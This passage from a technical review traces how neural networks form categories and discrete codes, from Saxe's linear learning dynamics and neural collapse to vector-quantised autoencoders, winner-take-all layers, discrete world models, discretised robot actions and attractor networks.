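$$\tau\frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = 2a_\alpha(s_\alpha - a_\alpha),\qquad a_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha}{1 + \left(\dfrac{s_\alpha}{a_\alpha^0} - 1\right)\exp(-2s_\alpha t/\tau)}.$$

The constant $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. The curve is a sigmoid, which stays near zero at first, then rises quickly and levels off. It starts slowly because the strength of a mode is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it. The error signal for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so while both are small, neither changes much.

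Starting from $\epsilon$, a mode comes within $\epsilon$ of its final strength after a time of about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the network takes $4.3\tau$ to learn to distinguish animals from plants ($s = 1.73$) and $6.9\tau$ to distinguish canary from salmon ($s = 1$). The learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value, apart from a logarithmic factor. At $2.8\tau$, the network has learned 90% of the broad distinction and 21% of the narrow one.

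A shallow network, with a single set of weights from items to properties, can represent the same predictions but learns them without stages. Its modes obey $\tau\, db/dt = s - b$, so if they start from zero, at any moment they have all completed the same fraction of their growth.

| Mode | Singular value | Half learned with a hidden layer | Half learned without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four items | 2.65 | 1.5τ | 0.7τ |
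| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ | 0.7τ |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1 | 3.5τ | 0.7τ |

The stages also produce temporary errors. Once the network has learned the broad distinction but not the narrow one, it treats a canary and a salmon as nearly the same and predicts the average of their properties for both. Its estimate that a salmon can fly rises to 0.38 at about $2.6\tau$, then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones, which nobody taught them. In a shallow network, the contributions of the modes cancel throughout training, so the error never appears.

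The network generalises new facts in the same way. Suppose someone teaches it that the canary has a new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. At $2.8\tau$ the network extends the property to the salmon with a strength of 0.82 and to the oak with a strength of 0.23. By the end of training these strengths have fallen to 0.37 and 0.14. Children's generalisations also tend to become more specific with age.

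The hidden layer is continuous at every stage, however, even though the network learns distinctions abruptly. When the animal-plant mode is half learned, the canary is 2.6 times as far from the oak as from the salmon in the hidden layer. By the end of training it is only 1.2 times as far, because the network has also learned to tell the two animals apart. The clusters are therefore clearest partway through training, and a snapshot taken then would make the network look more categorical than it is at the end.

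### What makes a category learnable

Saxe and colleagues also asked when a network can learn a category. A set such as "red things that cannot swim" is well defined, but people don't naturally learn it as a category. Psychologists had proposed that coherent categories consist of items that share many features, but this is circular, because finding the relevant features requires knowing the members, and vice versa.

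Suppose a world has $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features, and a category consists of $K_o$ of the items and $K_f$ of the features. Within the category each feature is present with probability $p$, and everywhere else with a lower probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues define the coherence of the category as

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}.$$

If $C$ is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category, because random variation in the features also produces modes and the network cannot distinguish a weak category from them. Above 1, the network recovers the members more accurately as $C$ grows. A mode contains both members and features, so the network finds them together, which removes the circularity.

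With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, while a category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71 and goes undetected. Saxe and colleagues describe the larger category as easily learned. This seems overstated, because standard formulas for noisy matrices of this kind give a correlation of only about 0.5 between the learned membership and the true one.

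For categories within categories, one definition of a category's coherence is its singular value. Networks learn distinctions with larger singular values faster, so they learn more coherent categories faster. Broad categories usually come first, but not always. If the properties of birds and fish were negatively correlated, the distinction between them could have a larger singular value than the one between animals and plants. This may help explain why people tend to learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", before "animal" or "robin".

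Whether the network forms categories depends on the data. When items fall into separate groups, the modes distinguish those groups, but when items form a ring in which each resembles its neighbours, the modes are smooth waves around the ring. Membership can also be graded. A sparrow lies further along the bird dimension than a penguin, which matches people's judgement that sparrows are more typical birds. The hidden layer therefore represents items as positions along useful dimensions, and another process has to turn those positions into symbols.

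A linear model cannot put both ends of a scale in one category and the middle in another. Saxe and colleagues add that understanding causes, adapting to context and assigning items to roles in an event all require nonlinear processing. Their solution also assumes uncorrelated inputs, whereas a real canary looks more like a robin than an oak. The order of learning seems to hold in nonlinear networks too, since earlier simulations of one showed the same progression from broad to narrow categories.

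### When labels supply the categories

This network learned to group canaries and salmon as animals from the statistics of their properties, without being given the category. An image classifier, by contrast, gets its categories from people, who label every training image.

In the linear model, if the network only has to learn the name of each of the four items, all the singular values are equal, and the network doesn't learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. If it only has to learn whether each item is an animal or a plant, the singular values for the narrow distinctions are zero. The canary and the salmon then end up in almost the same place in the hidden layer, because nothing in the task separates them.

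Real classifiers approach this second outcome late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called it neural collapse. It concerns the features, the vector $h$ that the last hidden layer produces for each image, and the linear classifier that turns this vector into a score for each class. As training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly, four things happen:

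1. The features of all images in a class approach the mean of that class.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles.
3. The classifier's weights for each class become proportional to that class's mean.
4. The classifier's decision reduces to choosing the nearest class mean.

The means of two classes end up at opposite points, those of three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and those of four at the corners of a tetrahedron. In general, the cosine of the angle between any two of $C$ class means is $-1/(C-1)$, which is the widest separation possible when all the angles are equal. After full collapse, the features of cats are therefore as far from those of dogs as from those of trucks, so the features still separate the classes but no longer show which classes are related.

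Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network on seven image datasets with equal numbers of images per class. They measured within-class variation by

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around their centre, and the dagger denotes a pseudoinverse. The measure fell during training in every combination, but the final values were very different. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reads them as about one ten-thousandth for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and more than 1 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the hardest dataset, then, "collapse" describes a direction of change better than an end state. The 2026 work adds that strong data augmentation, which alters training images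 at random and which Papyan and colleagues did not use, makes complete collapse even less likely.

Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, accuracy on new images improved in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three decreases were on ImageNet. These gains do not establish that collapse improves generalisation, since other things also changed during training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that features of test images did not collapse in the same way, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images was associated with worse test performance.

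### Why features collapse

Most proofs of collapse use a model that Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, describe as treating the features of every training image as free variables. The network before the last layer disappears from the problem, as if it could send any image anywhere. A typical version minimises

$$\text{average classification loss} + \lambda\big(\|W\|^2 + \|H\|^2\big),$$

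where $W$ contains the classifier's weights, $H$ contains all the features, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on their size.

At the minimum, all images in a class have the same features. For fixed weights, the loss is a convex function of the features, so moving every feature vector in a class to the class mean cannot increase the average loss. It also reduces the size penalty unless the vectors are already identical.

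The equal spacing follows from a similar argument. Let $h_c$ be the features of class $c$ and $w_c$ its weights. The margin $\langle w_c - w_{c'}, h_c\rangle$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of class $c'$. The loss is convex, so for a given average margin it is lowest when all the margins are equal. For a given total size of weights and features, the average margin is largest when both sets are centred at zero and $w_c$ is proportional to $h_c$. Equal margins then mean that $\|h_c\|^2 - \langle h_c, h_{c'}\rangle$ is the same for every pair, so the vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them. They also sum to zero, so each cosine must be $-1/(C-1)$. The argument requires at least $C-1$ dimensions and a penalty weak enough that the best solution does not have all weights and features equal to zero.

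This model leaves out the images, so it predicts collapse for any labels, even random ones. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment with random labels that supports the prediction. Collapse is therefore not evidence that the classes correspond to natural groups in the data.

More recent proofs take the data into account. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) shows that in a three-layer network, within-class variation must be small wherever the training loss and its gradient are both small. If the classes are well separated in the data, the test loss can also vanish. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the difference between within-class variation in the training sample and in the whole population by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training images in the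 class. Collapse on the training set is therefore better evidence of collapse on new images when each class has many examples. The paper also treats the shrinking of within-class variation as separate from the convergence of the training loss, which fits the observation that features keep changing after the training errors have disappeared.

### What survives inside a class

On the training set, a fully collapsed representation of an image determines its label but contains nothing else about the image. Suppose a network is trained on five classes, each made by merging two of ten equally common classes. Identifying the original class takes 3.32 bits and identifying the merged class takes 2.32, so full collapse would lose exactly 1 bit per image about the original class.

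Yang and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs without regard to meaning, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the five merged labels. The features collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures, but the two original classes within each cluster still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 epochs.

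To test how much information remained, they projected the features of each merged class to two dimensions, split each class in two with k-means, and trained a linear classifier on the original features using the clusters as labels. With the ten clusters matched to class names in the most favourable way, the classifier was right on more than 93% of test images, about as often as a network trained on all ten labels, so the features still held most of the information that the merged labels left out.

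This is possible because variation can be small and still carry a lot of information. Two groups that lie 0.01 apart and each have a width of 0.001 are as easy to tell apart as two groups that lie 1 apart and each have a width of 0.1. The usual measure of collapse also misses some variation, because the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$ counts only the directions in which the class means differ, of which there are at most $C-1$. With ten classes and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, at least 503 directions do not affect the measure, and subclasses could remain fully separate in them.

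During training, the features first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and these later moved together into five, one for each merged class. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random into two, giving twenty labels, the features again moved towards ten clusters first. The features thus clustered by image similarity early in training and by label later.

How much structure survives depends on the subclasses and the network. When one label covered a natural category, such as five kinds of vehicle, bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. The merged CIFAR-10 classes remained separate in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design.

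A classifier can also preserve similarities between whole classes. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* reports that networks trained only to name objects arranged them in a hierarchy much like that of WordNet, a database of words that people organised by meaning. The labels did not include these relations, so the hierarchy probably came from similarities among the images, which the linear theory had excluded by assumption.

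*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model of images of living things in which variation within a species remains after extensive training, in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. One reason the paper gives is that there are far more species than the model's 768 dimensions, so the conditions of the usual proofs do not hold. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that orthogonal variation can be harmless for classification because it does not change the model's predictions. In its experiments on textures, networks with less variation in the directions that do affect predictions tended to be more accurate. A network can therefore be nearly collapsed for its trained task and still keep details that another task might need.

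### The cost for new tasks

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) measured how much collapse harms performance when the classes change. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, adding a term to the loss that kept features spread out in the encoder, the main part of the network. They placed a projector on top of the encoder, made of two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse. They then trained new classifiers on the features from each part to recognise the classes of eight other datasets. They also tested whether the network could reject images from these datasets as unfamiliar, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

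| Network and part | Within-class variation | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

The more collapsed features were much worse for learning new classes but better for detecting unfamiliar images. Both results make sense if collapse discards detail within the old classes and leaves empty space between them, where an unfamiliar image can stand out. But the projector also differs from the encoder in depth and has fixed weights, so collapse may not explain the whole difference in performance.

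Comparisons between whole networks are less clear. The method reduced the transfer error of an ordinary VGG17 from 49.5% to 41.9%, but left that of ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, almost unchanged at about 53%. Part of VGG17's gain came from normalising the encoder's activations differently. With the usual batch normalisation, the rest of the method gave an error of 52.0%. The new normalisation also reduced collapse, so the experiment does not separate the effect of reduced collapse from other effects of the normalisation.

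### Why language models collapse less

A language model also classifies, since it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. We can put all contexts followed by the same token in one class and ask whether their features collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024) tested this in *Linguistic Collapse* by training 230 small transformers, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on simple children's stories. None of the usual conditions for collapse held, because there were 29,233 tokens but at most 1,024 dimensions, some tokens were far more common than others, and training stopped after at most ten passes through the data.

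The next token is also often uncertain. In these stories, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three quarters of the time. The model has to give this context a single vector, although its occurrences belong to several classes. If the vector moved all the way to the mean for the comma, the model could no longer express the remaining uncertainty. To predict well, a model can merge contexts that give the same forecast, as causal states do, but it can't merge all contexts that precede the same token.

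Wu and Papyan nevertheless found that larger models and longer training reduced the variation within classes, and that models with less variation predicted new text better. The class means could not all be equally far apart in so few dimensions, but they became more evenly spread. The classifier's weights did not consistently align with the class means as the models grew.

Model size could explain why less within-class variation went with better predictions, so Wu and Papyan also compared 21 copies of one model that differed only in the random order of the training data. Among these copies, within-class variation accounted for 19% of the differences in validation loss, with a $p$-value of 0.0485. The share of contexts for which the model's prediction matched the nearest class mean accounted for 49%. The relation with within-class variation is weak once size is fixed. These results come only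 from small models trained for a single pass through the data.

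## Networks built with a discrete layer

The networks described so far had continuous hidden vectors, and any categories were groups of those vectors. A designer can instead build in a layer with only finitely many states. The network then has to use discrete codes whether or not the data fall into groups, and training determines only what each code stands for.

### A codebook inside a network

A standard design, the vector-quantised autoencoder, comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). An autoencoder compresses an input and then reconstructs it. In this version, an encoder turns the input into a vector $z$, and the discrete layer replaces $z$ with the nearest of $K$ codebook vectors:

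$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - e_j\|^2,\qquad z_q = e_k.$$

A decoder then reconstructs the input from $e_k$ alone. For images, the layer usually assigns a code to each location, so a picture becomes a grid of code numbers. The codebook and the network learn together, whereas HuBERT's speech units came from clustering a network's vectors after each round of training.

Networks learn from gradients, which describe how a small change in each number would change the error. A small change in $z$ usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the true gradient is zero and the encoder can't learn from it. The straight-through estimator instead computes the gradient for $z_q$ and uses it as the gradient for $z$. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that these gradients are biased but work anyway.

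The full loss has three terms:

$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \|\mathrm{sg}(z) - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z - \mathrm{sg}(e_k)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity as a constant. The middle term moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output, much as k-means moves a centre towards its points. The last one, the commitment term, moves the encoder's output towards the code.

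The commitment term can stop an encoder from switching back and forth between codes, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the codes are fixed at 0 and 1, the decoder outputs the code unchanged, and the correct output is 0.8. Without a commitment term, an encoder that starts at $z = 0.4$ selects code 0. The copied gradient is $2(0-0.8) = -1.6$, so a step size of 0.1 raises $z$ to 0.56 and the code becomes 1. The output is now too high, so the gradient pushes $z$ back down, and two steps later the code is 0 again. The switching continues, and the encoder eventually uses code 1 on four of every five steps, which makes the average output 0.8. With a commitment term of weight $\beta = 1$, $z$ settles at 0.8 and the code stays at 1.

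The term also keeps $z$ close to $z_q$, where the copied gradient is more accurate, as *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) explains. Without the term, the encoder's outputs can grow without bound, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019). Because the loss pulls the vectors and codes together, tight clusters around the codes after training are not evidence that the data contained clusters.

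Many codes may also go unused, a problem known as codebook collapse (which is unrelated to neural collapse). Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace it to the encoder, which keeps changing during training. Only chosen codes follow the changes, so the others fall behind and become even less likely to be chosen. Lu and colleagues tried two remedies, one that moves unchosen codes along with the encoder and one that transforms the whole codebook at once. On photographs of faces, both brought nearly all codes into use and improved reconstruction over earlier variants. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) uses a simpler remedy, which resets any code rarely chosen in the last ten batches to an average of recent encoder outputs. This also improved reconstruction.

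*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out that counting the codes in use can miss the problem, because one code may account for almost all the inputs. If 1,024 codes are equally common, they carry 10 bits. If one code takes 99% of the inputs and the rest share the other 1% equally, the codes carry only 0.18 bits, even though all of them are in use. By the data-processing inequality, they can't provide more than 0.18 bits about anything else.

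### Winner-take-all layers

A winner-take-all layer divides its units into groups. In each group, the unit with the highest score outputs 1 and the others output 0. A layer of 25 units in five groups of five has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible states. Neuroscientists have proposed that circuits in the cortex work in a similar way, with active neurons suppressing competing neurons through inhibitory neurons.

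This layer has the same problem with gradients. The Gumbel-softmax estimator deals with it by adding random noise $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$ to each score $a_i$, where $u_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With this noise, unit $i$ wins with probability $e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$, the usual softmax formula. To get a gradient, the estimator replaces the choice of a winner with the smooth function

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((a_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((a_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

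As the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero, $y$ approaches the hard choice. In the straight-through version, the layer outputs the hard choice but training uses the gradient of $y$. Because of the noise, the layer can select units that don't yet have the highest score.

### Recovering the causes of an input

*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) proves that such a layer can recover the categories that produced the data. Suppose $m$ factors, such as colour and shape, each have $l$ possible values. A vector $z$ has $ml$ entries, one for each value of each factor. The $m$ entries for the values present are 1, and the rest are 0. The network receives only $x = \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each combination of values a different $x$.

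The network has to solve $n$ tasks. Each asks for the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the correct probability has the form

$$P(A_i = 1\,|\,z) = \sigma(w_i\cdot z),\qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The encoder feeds a winner-take-all layer with $m$ groups of $l$ units, and a single layer of weights turns that layer's output $\hat z$ into the predictions. Each value of each factor therefore adds a fixed amount of evidence for or against a yes prediction. For example, red and soft might each count as evidence that a fruit is ripe.

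The theorem requires that the tasks differ enough for the matrix $W$ of their weights to have full rank, and that the network predicts every task perfectly for every combination of values. Then $\hat z$ equals $z$ up to relabelling, so each group stands for one factor and each unit for one of its values. The proof goes as follows:

1. The function $\sigma$ never gives the same output for two inputs, so perfect prediction means that $W_{\text{out}}\hat z = Wz$, where $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the network's output weights. Because $W$ has full rank, we can solve for $z$, and every entry of $z$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $\hat z$. Different combinations must therefore have different codes, so all $l^m$ codes occur.
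2. Take one entry of $z$, such as "red", and change the winner in one group while leaving the other groups alone. The weighted sum must remain 0 or 1, so the weights in that group have at most two different values, which differ by 1.
3. If the weights varied in two groups, switching both winners from the lower to the higher weight would raise the sum by 2. This is impossible, so the weights vary in exactly one group.
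4. "Red" is 1 in a fraction $1/l$ of the combinations, and so is each unit. Exactly one unit in the group therefore has the higher weight, and it is active exactly when the colour is red.
5. If "red" and "green" corresponded to units in different groups, some code would activate both. All the colours must therefore belong to the same group.

Gutheil and colleagues proved this for factors with equal numbers of values and expect the extension to unequal numbers to be straightforward.

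A different code can preserve as much information without separating the factors. Suppose the colour is red or green and the shape is round or long. One group could encode the colour and the other whether the object is one of "red and round" or "green and long". This code identifies all four objects, but the linear output layer rules it out because the shape is not a weighted sum of the code's units. Without the winner-take-all layer, the proof would stop at the first step, and each hidden unit could still contain a mixture of colour and shape.

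The factors in the theorem are discrete from the start, and the tasks depend on them, so the theorem explains how a network can find categories, not how categories arise from continuous causes. The input has continuous coordinates but can take only as many values as there are combinations of factors. The condition on $\Phi$ also rules out the kind of overlap found in Mess3, where different hidden states could produce the same token.

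### Testing the theorem

In the main experiment, five factors had five values each. A fixed random network turned each of the 3,125 combinations into 70 numbers, and Gutheil and colleagues trained the winner-take-all network on 30 tasks. Three of five runs solved the tasks, with an average error below one in a million, and all three recovered the factors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the perfect solution, and the other two runs didn't find it. Ordinary softmax units, which don't make a hard choice, also failed because they often had no clear winner.

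Full rank requires at least 25 tasks here, but the proof also works with 20. Each factor has exactly one active value, so the vectors $z$ differ in only $25 - 5 = 20$ independent directions, and 20 sufficiently different tasks determine $z$. Consistent with this, three of five runs with 20 tasks solved them all and recovered the factors, while no run succeeded with 15 or fewer. The failures barely test the theorem, however. The network could always use the factors themselves, so a perfect solution exists for any number of tasks, and training with few tasks did not find it.

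Gutheil and colleagues also tried cases outside the assumptions:

| Setting | Values of the factors | Units per group | Runs with full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the theorem | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 3 of 5 |
| More units than values | 5, 8, 5, 3, 9 | 10 | 4 of 5 |
| The same, with five irrelevant factors added | 5, 8, 5, 3, 9 | 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Images of coloured shapes | 3, 8, 8, 10 | 10 | 3 of 5 |

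When a group had spare units, several units often stood for the same value. This still counts as recovery, because the value is present exactly when one of its units is active. But spare units also allow the network to mix factors. In the failed run in the second setting, two units each stood for either of two values of one factor. Spare units in a group with ten units for a three-valued factor resolved the ambiguity.

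The image experiment needed an extra penalty that encouraged the output layer to use few units. One of the runs that failed to recover every value found only 26 of 29, even though its task error was almost the same as that of the successful runs, so good predictions alone don't guarantee recovery here. Gutheil and colleagues also made the positions in these images discrete by keeping only eight of the 32 in each direction. None of their experiments included a factor that varied continuously.

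The recovered codes helped a classifier learn a new task from few examples. With 100 examples, a classifier that used the codes from the second setting scored 0.993 on new combinations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the scrambled input scored 0.973 even with 4,400 examples. When one pair of values never occurred together in the training examples, the classifiers scored 0.987 and 0.917, respectively. However, the network that produced the codes had already learned 50 related tasks from inputs drawn from all combinations, while the other classifier had no prior training. Comparing the codes with a continuous hidden layer trained on the same 50 tasks would better isolate the effect of discreteness.

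### Agents that predict their environment

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, so the agent can try out actions in the model first. The Dreamer series of agents made this approach well known in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. The first Dreamer described each state partly with continuous Gaussian variables. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced DreamerV2, which replaced these with categorical variables and performed better on Atari video games. A larger number of two-valued variables did worse than the categorical ones. The categorical version used straight-through gradients, while the Gaussian version used a different estimator, so comparing these two versions does not isolate the effect of discreteness.

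*DreamingV2* (2022) uses a similar format, with 32 variables that each take one of 32 values. The code is discrete, but it has $32^{32}$ possible states (160 bits), far more than a short list of categories.

Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, tested discrete states more systematically on simulated robots. Their encoder squeezes each number $x$ into a fixed range and rounds it:

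$$x \mapsto \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2\rfloor\,\tanh x\big).$$

With $L = 5$ there are five levels, rescaled to $-1$, $-0.5$, 0, 0.5 and 1. The codebook is fixed in advance, so it needs no training. Each state has 512 parts. Each part combines a five-level number with a three-level one, which makes 15 possible codes per part and about 2,000 bits per state. Given the current state and an action, the model predicts a probability for each possible code of the next state. During training it samples from these probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax estimator to predict several steps ahead.

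Scannell and colleagues changed one component at a time. With squared error and no sampling, discrete states reached the same performance as continuous ones with less experience. Sampling the predictions and training with a classification loss improved the discrete version further. Classification without sampling did not improve it as much, so they attribute the further improvement to the sampling.

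They also compared codes that contain the same information. In a one-hot code, every pair of states is equally far apart, whereas in their codebook, neighbouring levels have similar vectors. When the part of the model that predicts the next state used one-hot codes, the agent learned nothing. When only the parts that predict rewards and choose actions used them, the agent needed no more experience than with the codebook, except on one difficult walking task, but training took much longer. The discrete codes therefore worked best when they preserved closeness, which Smolensky regarded as a property of subsymbolic patterns.

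### Why discrete states might help

One proposed reason is that the future may have several outcomes. A categorical model can give each outcome its own probability, while a model trained with squared error has to predict their average, as with the hidden speech sounds. But Scannell and colleagues found that random predictions helped even in deterministic environments, where some uncertainty might come from the rounding, as it did when an observer recorded the tent map as left or right. A continuous model that predicted a mixture of Gaussians could also represent several outcomes, but it helped only sometimes on one set of tasks and did much worse on another, so the ability to represent several futures isn't enough.

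Rounding might also prevent errors from accumulating over many steps. With levels 0.5 apart, rounding removes any error below 0.25, but a larger error leads to the wrong level. Scannell and colleagues mention this explanation but did not test it directly. When their planner chooses actions, it replaces the predicted codes with their probability-weighted average instead of rounding. This average need not be a valid code. Error correction therefore can't explain the accuracy of these planned sequences, although it may help during training. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) still list accumulating errors among the field's persistent problems.

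That leaves easier optimisation as the most plausible reason. The comparison between codes with the same information supports it, but it doesn't explain why sampling from discrete codes works better than sampling from continuous distributions. The practical advantage also depends on the rest of the system. Over 80 tasks, with three runs of each, the full agent generally matched TD-MPC2, an agent with continuous states. TD-MPC2 improved with the new discrete states, but DreamerV3, a later Dreamer agent, did not. Scannell and colleagues also tuned some of their agent's settings for particular tasks.

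### Discrete outputs for continuous movements

A robot's movements are continuous, so most current robot models predict them as continuous numbers. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) divided each coordinate of a movement into 512 equal bins and trained networks to choose a bin. Using the centre of the correct bin gives an error of at most about 0.1% of the coordinate's range.

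Besides robot tasks, they tested the method on artificial curves, where they could control the fine detail directly. When the target was a broad wave with a small, fast wave added, continuous regression had about 250 times lower error than a network that chose bins. When a square wave with sudden jumps replaced the small wave, the network that chose bins had 3.2 times lower squared error. Continuous regression rounded off the corners, while the chosen bin could jump even though the scores behind it changed smoothly. The added waves also differed in size, so the jumps may not fully explain the reversal.

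The width of the bins does not explain the large error on the smooth curve, which was far above the limit that width imposes. Another control used regression to predict the bin centres and behaved like ordinary continuous regression on both curves. The difference therefore comes from treating the bins as categories, through some combination of the classification loss, the separate scores and the choice of the highest score, rather than from using discrete target values.

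Results on robot tasks were less clear. Yi and colleagues trained networks to imitate demonstrations by predicting 24 steps at a time, and measured how often the robot succeeded on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. Some networks made their predictions in one pass, while others refined them over several. Guidance makes the network favour movements that are more likely given what the robot sees than they are in general.

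| Prediction | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, one pass | 38.8% | not applicable |
| Discrete, one pass | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Discrete, one time step after another | 42.8% | 48.3% |
| Continuous, refined | 51–52% | 52.4% |
| Discrete, refined | 52.3% | 53.9% |

In this table, discrete regression beats continuous regression only with guidance, although Yi and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. (Bins with equal numbers of examples, instead of equal widths, reached 49.8% without guidance.) The two refined methods differ by less than the variation between evaluation runs.

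The one-pass discrete network is prone to factorisation error because it chooses each step separately. If the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, each step's probabilities may be correct, but the network can still combine the start of one route with the end of the other. Refinement reduces this error because each pass takes the other choices into account. With ten passes, the average number of ambiguous predictions per 24-step sequence fell from 3.0 to 0.6. Guidance also reduces the error by making one route dominate.

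Continuous regression has the opposite weakness: it averages the routes and smooths the motion. In the median case, its predictions had only 4% to 29% of the demonstrations' jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), depending on the dataset. The one-pass discrete network's predictions had 29% to 131%, though factorisation error may account for some of this. The average distance between predicted and demonstrated positions did not consistently predict success, so keeping it low was evidently not the main requirement of the tasks.

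The bins also became less like arbitrary symbols during training. In another pair of networks trained on real robots, Yi and colleagues found that 88% of the bins they examined in the one-pass network had output weights most similar to those of a direct neighbour. In the refined network, all of them did. The refined network's loss treated all wrong bins alike, so the network apparently learned the order of the bins from the data.

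### Symbols as stable states

An attractor network can produce discrete states without choosing a nearest code or a winner. Its activity changes continuously until it settles into one of several stable patterns, called attractors. All the starting points that lead to the same attractor form its basin. A simple example with one variable is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3.$$

Every positive starting value moves towards $+1$ and every negative one towards $-1$. A value that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.9 after 1.3 units of time, while one that starts at 0.1 takes 3.0 and one that starts at 0.01 takes 5.3. Until the system settles, its value therefore still reflects how doubtful the input was. After that, only the sign remains, as with a cut at zero.

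At any finite time, the state is a smooth function of the starting value, so training can use its true gradient. But as the categories become sharper, most inputs again provide almost no gradient. After 3 units of time, for example, a small change in the starting value grows to 20 times its original size if that value is zero, but shrinks to 2% of it if the value is 0.5.

*AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) explains that settling also corrects noise in the input, because a disturbed pattern returns to its attractor if it stays in the same basin. Rounding might correct errors in a world model in the same way. The paper also describes networks whose attractors form a continuous surface, which can move easily between neighbouring states but do not create categories. It suggests that real brains probably combine features of both kinds of network.

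*Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) describes how a walking robot's gaits can be attractors of its movement. Because there are only a few of these gaits, other networks could use them as "proto-symbols". These categories come from the dynamics of the robot's body and its surroundings, not from clusters in a fixed dataset.

A symbol system in Harnad's sense needs rules for combining symbols, so a few stable states are not enough. *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics* addresses this by training basins that correspond to sequences of symbols, so that they can share parts. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) describes a system of differential equations that works as a memory for combinations of features. When the input contains one feature of a stored object, the system settles into that object's attractor and retrieves its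 other features. If no attractor matches a new set of features, the system forms a new attractor. The number of stable states can therefore grow with experience, whereas it is fixed in the codebooks and winner-take-all layers above.

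## Large language models: word categories and role-filler structure

A large language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. This input is already discrete because people divided the world into words before the model saw any text. The model first converts each token into a continuous vector, called the input embedding, and every later layer adjusts that vector according to the surrounding tokens. The design does not require the vectors for "robin" and "sparrow" to be similar, or reserve part of a vector for the subject of a sentence. If the vectors group words into categories and record how words combine, training must have produced that structure.

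### Noun categories in embeddings

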